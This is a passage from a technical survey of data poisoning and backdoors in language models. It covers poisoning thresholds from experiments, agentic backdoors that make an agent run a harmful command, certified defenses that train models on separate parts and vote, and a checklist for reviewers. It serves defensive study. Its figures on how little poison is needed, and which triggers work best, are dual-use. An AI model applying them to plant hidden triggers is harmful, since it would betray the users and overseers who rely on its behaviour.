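where R₀ is the error on ordinary inputs and R₁ the error on triggered ones. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a backdoor that always works adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to R. A random test of 10,000 inputs has a 99 per cent chance of containing no triggered input at all. But the attacker can choose when to use the trigger, so for the victim q may suddenly be 1.

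Accurate parameter estimates do not remove this problem. If the weights of a linear model are wrong by 0.01 in a direction where ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the score of a typical input changes by about 0.01. The score of an input displaced by 500 in the same direction changes by 5, which may be enough to reverse the decision.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) distinguishes guarantees about a distribution from guarantees about a single input. It classes the guarantees of the 2016 robust estimators, including the filter, as distributional. These guarantees limit the error in a mean or the average error of a model, usually under assumptions about the clean data. They do not cover a particular input that clean data would almost never produce.

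### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The clearest evidence of this gap comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and used poisoned documents to plant a trigger that made the models produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

An average poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000. The largest model's training data had 260 billion tokens, which gives

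ε = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016 per cent. A breakdown point of one half is about 300,000 times as large. Even the low limit of 4.8 per cent for M-estimators of spread in twenty dimensions is about 30,000 times as large. Only estimators such as the ordinary mean have a lower breakdown point than this.

The result is consistent with the theory, because these models did not break down and wrote normally until the trigger appeared. For data with bounded variance, the filter guarantees that the error in the mean is at most of order √ε, which is about 0.001 standard deviations here. An error that small would rarely matter when estimating an average, but the same amount of poison was enough to create a working backdoor.

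Fine-tuning gave similar results. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the backdoor worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they studied only simple behaviours.

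Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both limits. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent run a harmful command. Its success rate is the share of prompts on which the agent runs the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts. The table gives the results for a model with 4 billion parameters and a trigger that does not occur in normal text.

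| Poisoned share of the training data | Poisoned documents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Each row comes from one training run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal in the last two rows to noise. Ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed produced only a weak backdoor, so the number needed may not be the same for all behaviours.

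A trigger that can occur in normal use was much more effective. At 0.1 per cent poison, it succeeded on 13 per cent of prompts in the smallest model, 52 per cent in the middle one and 93 per cent in the largest. All three had the same amount of training data, so the larger models seem more vulnerable to the same poison. Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poison and found that the one harder to filter was usually more effective.

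*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs of a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. The paper counts a backdoor as planted if it works at least 90 per cent of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. This threshold is higher than the one Souly and colleagues found, but a larger clean dataset again gave no protection.

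*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on a simplified network with one neuron. If the poisoned share is π, the trigger strength needed for a given effect is proportional to π^(−1/2) when the network's features are fixed and to π^(−1/4) when they are learned. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must therefore be 100 times as strong with fixed features but only 10 times as strong with learned ones.

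Tran and colleagues' proof about spectral signatures requires a separation between representations that also grows like one over the square root of the poisoned share, so it would grow 100-fold if that share fell 10,000-fold. The comparison is only suggestive, because trigger strength and separation between representations are different quantities. But it fits the experiments in which poison was too rare for the filter to find and still common enough to plant a backdoor.

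### Training on separate parts and voting

Another approach is to limit how much the poison can change without trying to find it. Deep Partition Aggregation, the method that Levine and Feizi propose, works as follows:

1. Assign every training example to one of k parts with a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let the k models vote on each new input.

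Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is certain to stay the same after any

⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

additions or removals, apart from a small adjustment for ties. With votes of 31 and 12, for example, the prediction is safe against nine changes. Altering an existing example counts as two, because it removes one example and adds another.

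This guarantee holds for the input the models are voting on, even if that input contains a trigger. It also holds whether or not the poisoned examples form a cluster, and even if the attacker knows the method.

The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which the vote is correct and guaranteed for half the test inputs.

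| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

The method works well for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from 20 to 50 examples. On CIFAR-10, it is about 20 percentage points less accurate than the networks in the backdoor experiments, and it tolerates only nine changes in 50,000 examples, or 0.018 per cent. The highest possible guarantee with k models is k/2, so using more models raises it, but the models are then weaker and disagree more often.

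The guarantees are much larger if only the labels can be wrong, because each model can then learn general features from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models tolerated 392 changed labels with 89 per cent accuracy.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each example in more than one model. If a model needs n clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of N examples can supply at most N/n separate models, so voting can tolerate at most about N/(2n) changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no method can tolerate more than on the order of N/n changes. If the conjecture is correct, there is little room for improvement beyond constant factors, and tasks that take a lot of data to learn are inherently easy to poison.

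Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend voting to language models. Generated text needs extra care because a change in one token affects every token after it. They distinguish a guarantee that the output will not change at all from a guarantee that it will not change to a specific harmful output. The second is easier to give because the attacker must gather enough votes for one particular answer.

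One experiment divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a small model, which learned to choose between 150 software tools. For the typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to force a different valid tool call, almost the maximum possible. The copies' vote chose the correct tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. A guaranteed answer can therefore still be wrong. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

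Guarantees for longer text are weaker. Ordinary voting among 20 models trained on human preferences between answers could guarantee the first token against nine changed examples for only 10 to 46 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. But voting can help even where no guarantee applies. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data, the attack worked up to 49 per cent of the time on a single model but at most 6 per cent on the vote. This may be partly because a majority vote suppresses behaviour that each model shows less than half the time, so a backdoor that nearly always worked in every model would probably survive.

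### Dividing the data by source

Levine and Feizi assign examples to parts individually, which works well against an attacker who controls a few separate examples but poorly when one source supplies many bad ones. With 50 parts, 100 bad examples from one source would land in about 43 parts on average, and the guarantee would be lost.

If the analyst instead keeps each source's data together in one part, those 100 examples can change only one vote. The proof requires only that each unit affect one part, so it also works when the unit is a source. The votes of 31 and 12 would then be safe against nine bad sources of any size. Clustered records are kept in one block for the same reason when computing a median of means.

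The rule that assigns a source to a part must not depend on which other sources are present, or adding one source could change several parts. A guarantee against nine corrupted sources could still fail if an attacker can open ten accounts. Accuracy may also suffer, because some models would learn mainly from one large source. If only one source covers a rare disease, only one model will learn about it, and the other 49 will outvote it.

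Assigning documents to models individually might protect against backdoors in a different way. If the number of poisoned documents determines whether an attack works, spreading 250 of them over 50 models leaves about five in each, far below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. This is an extrapolation, and training 50 language models on separate data would make each of them weaker. Dividing by source would instead concentrate the poison in a few models and rely on the others to outvote them.

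### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who has to decide whether a cleaned dataset is safe to use should ask for these checks:

1. Attacks by people who know the filter and want to beat it. They should try tight groups, scattered examples and poison that resembles a natural subgroup, because each filter assumes a particular pattern.

2. An estimate of how many poisoned examples could remain, as a number and not only as a percentage. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents, an auditor must inspect a random 1.2 per cent of the dataset and recognise poison on sight. For the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, that means reading about 3 billion tokens.

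3. The number of examples that the filter deletes when none are poisoned. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, spectral signatures deleted 15 per cent of a clean dataset and SPECTRE deleted 1.5 per cent. The reviewer should also see which groups the deleted examples came from.

4. Tests on the finished model. The backdoors in the study by Hu and colleagues rarely showed after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which users give it instructions. They emerged when clean fine-tuning taught it that format.

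5. Tests of suspicious data mixed with clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained a model on 30,000 examples, some of which taught it to answer in German when the user had a certain name. The backdoor worked 59 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned, but never when all of them were. Someone who tested the poisoned examples alone would have concluded that they were harmless.

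6. Several training runs. Near the threshold in *SilentCall*, the random seed decided whether the backdoor took hold, and the training loss gave no warning. One clean result is therefore weak evidence.

7. Error rates for each important subgroup, with enough test cases in each to detect a failure. If a trusted base model exists, the reviewer should also ask where the new model's answers differ most from it.

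8. The exact terms of any guarantee. It should state whether it counts examples or sources, how many it tolerates, what share of inputs it covers and how accurate the model is on them.

9. Protection that still works if the filter has failed. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what the system is allowed to do and checking risky commands before it runs them, since a backdoor has to produce a harmful action whatever its trigger is.
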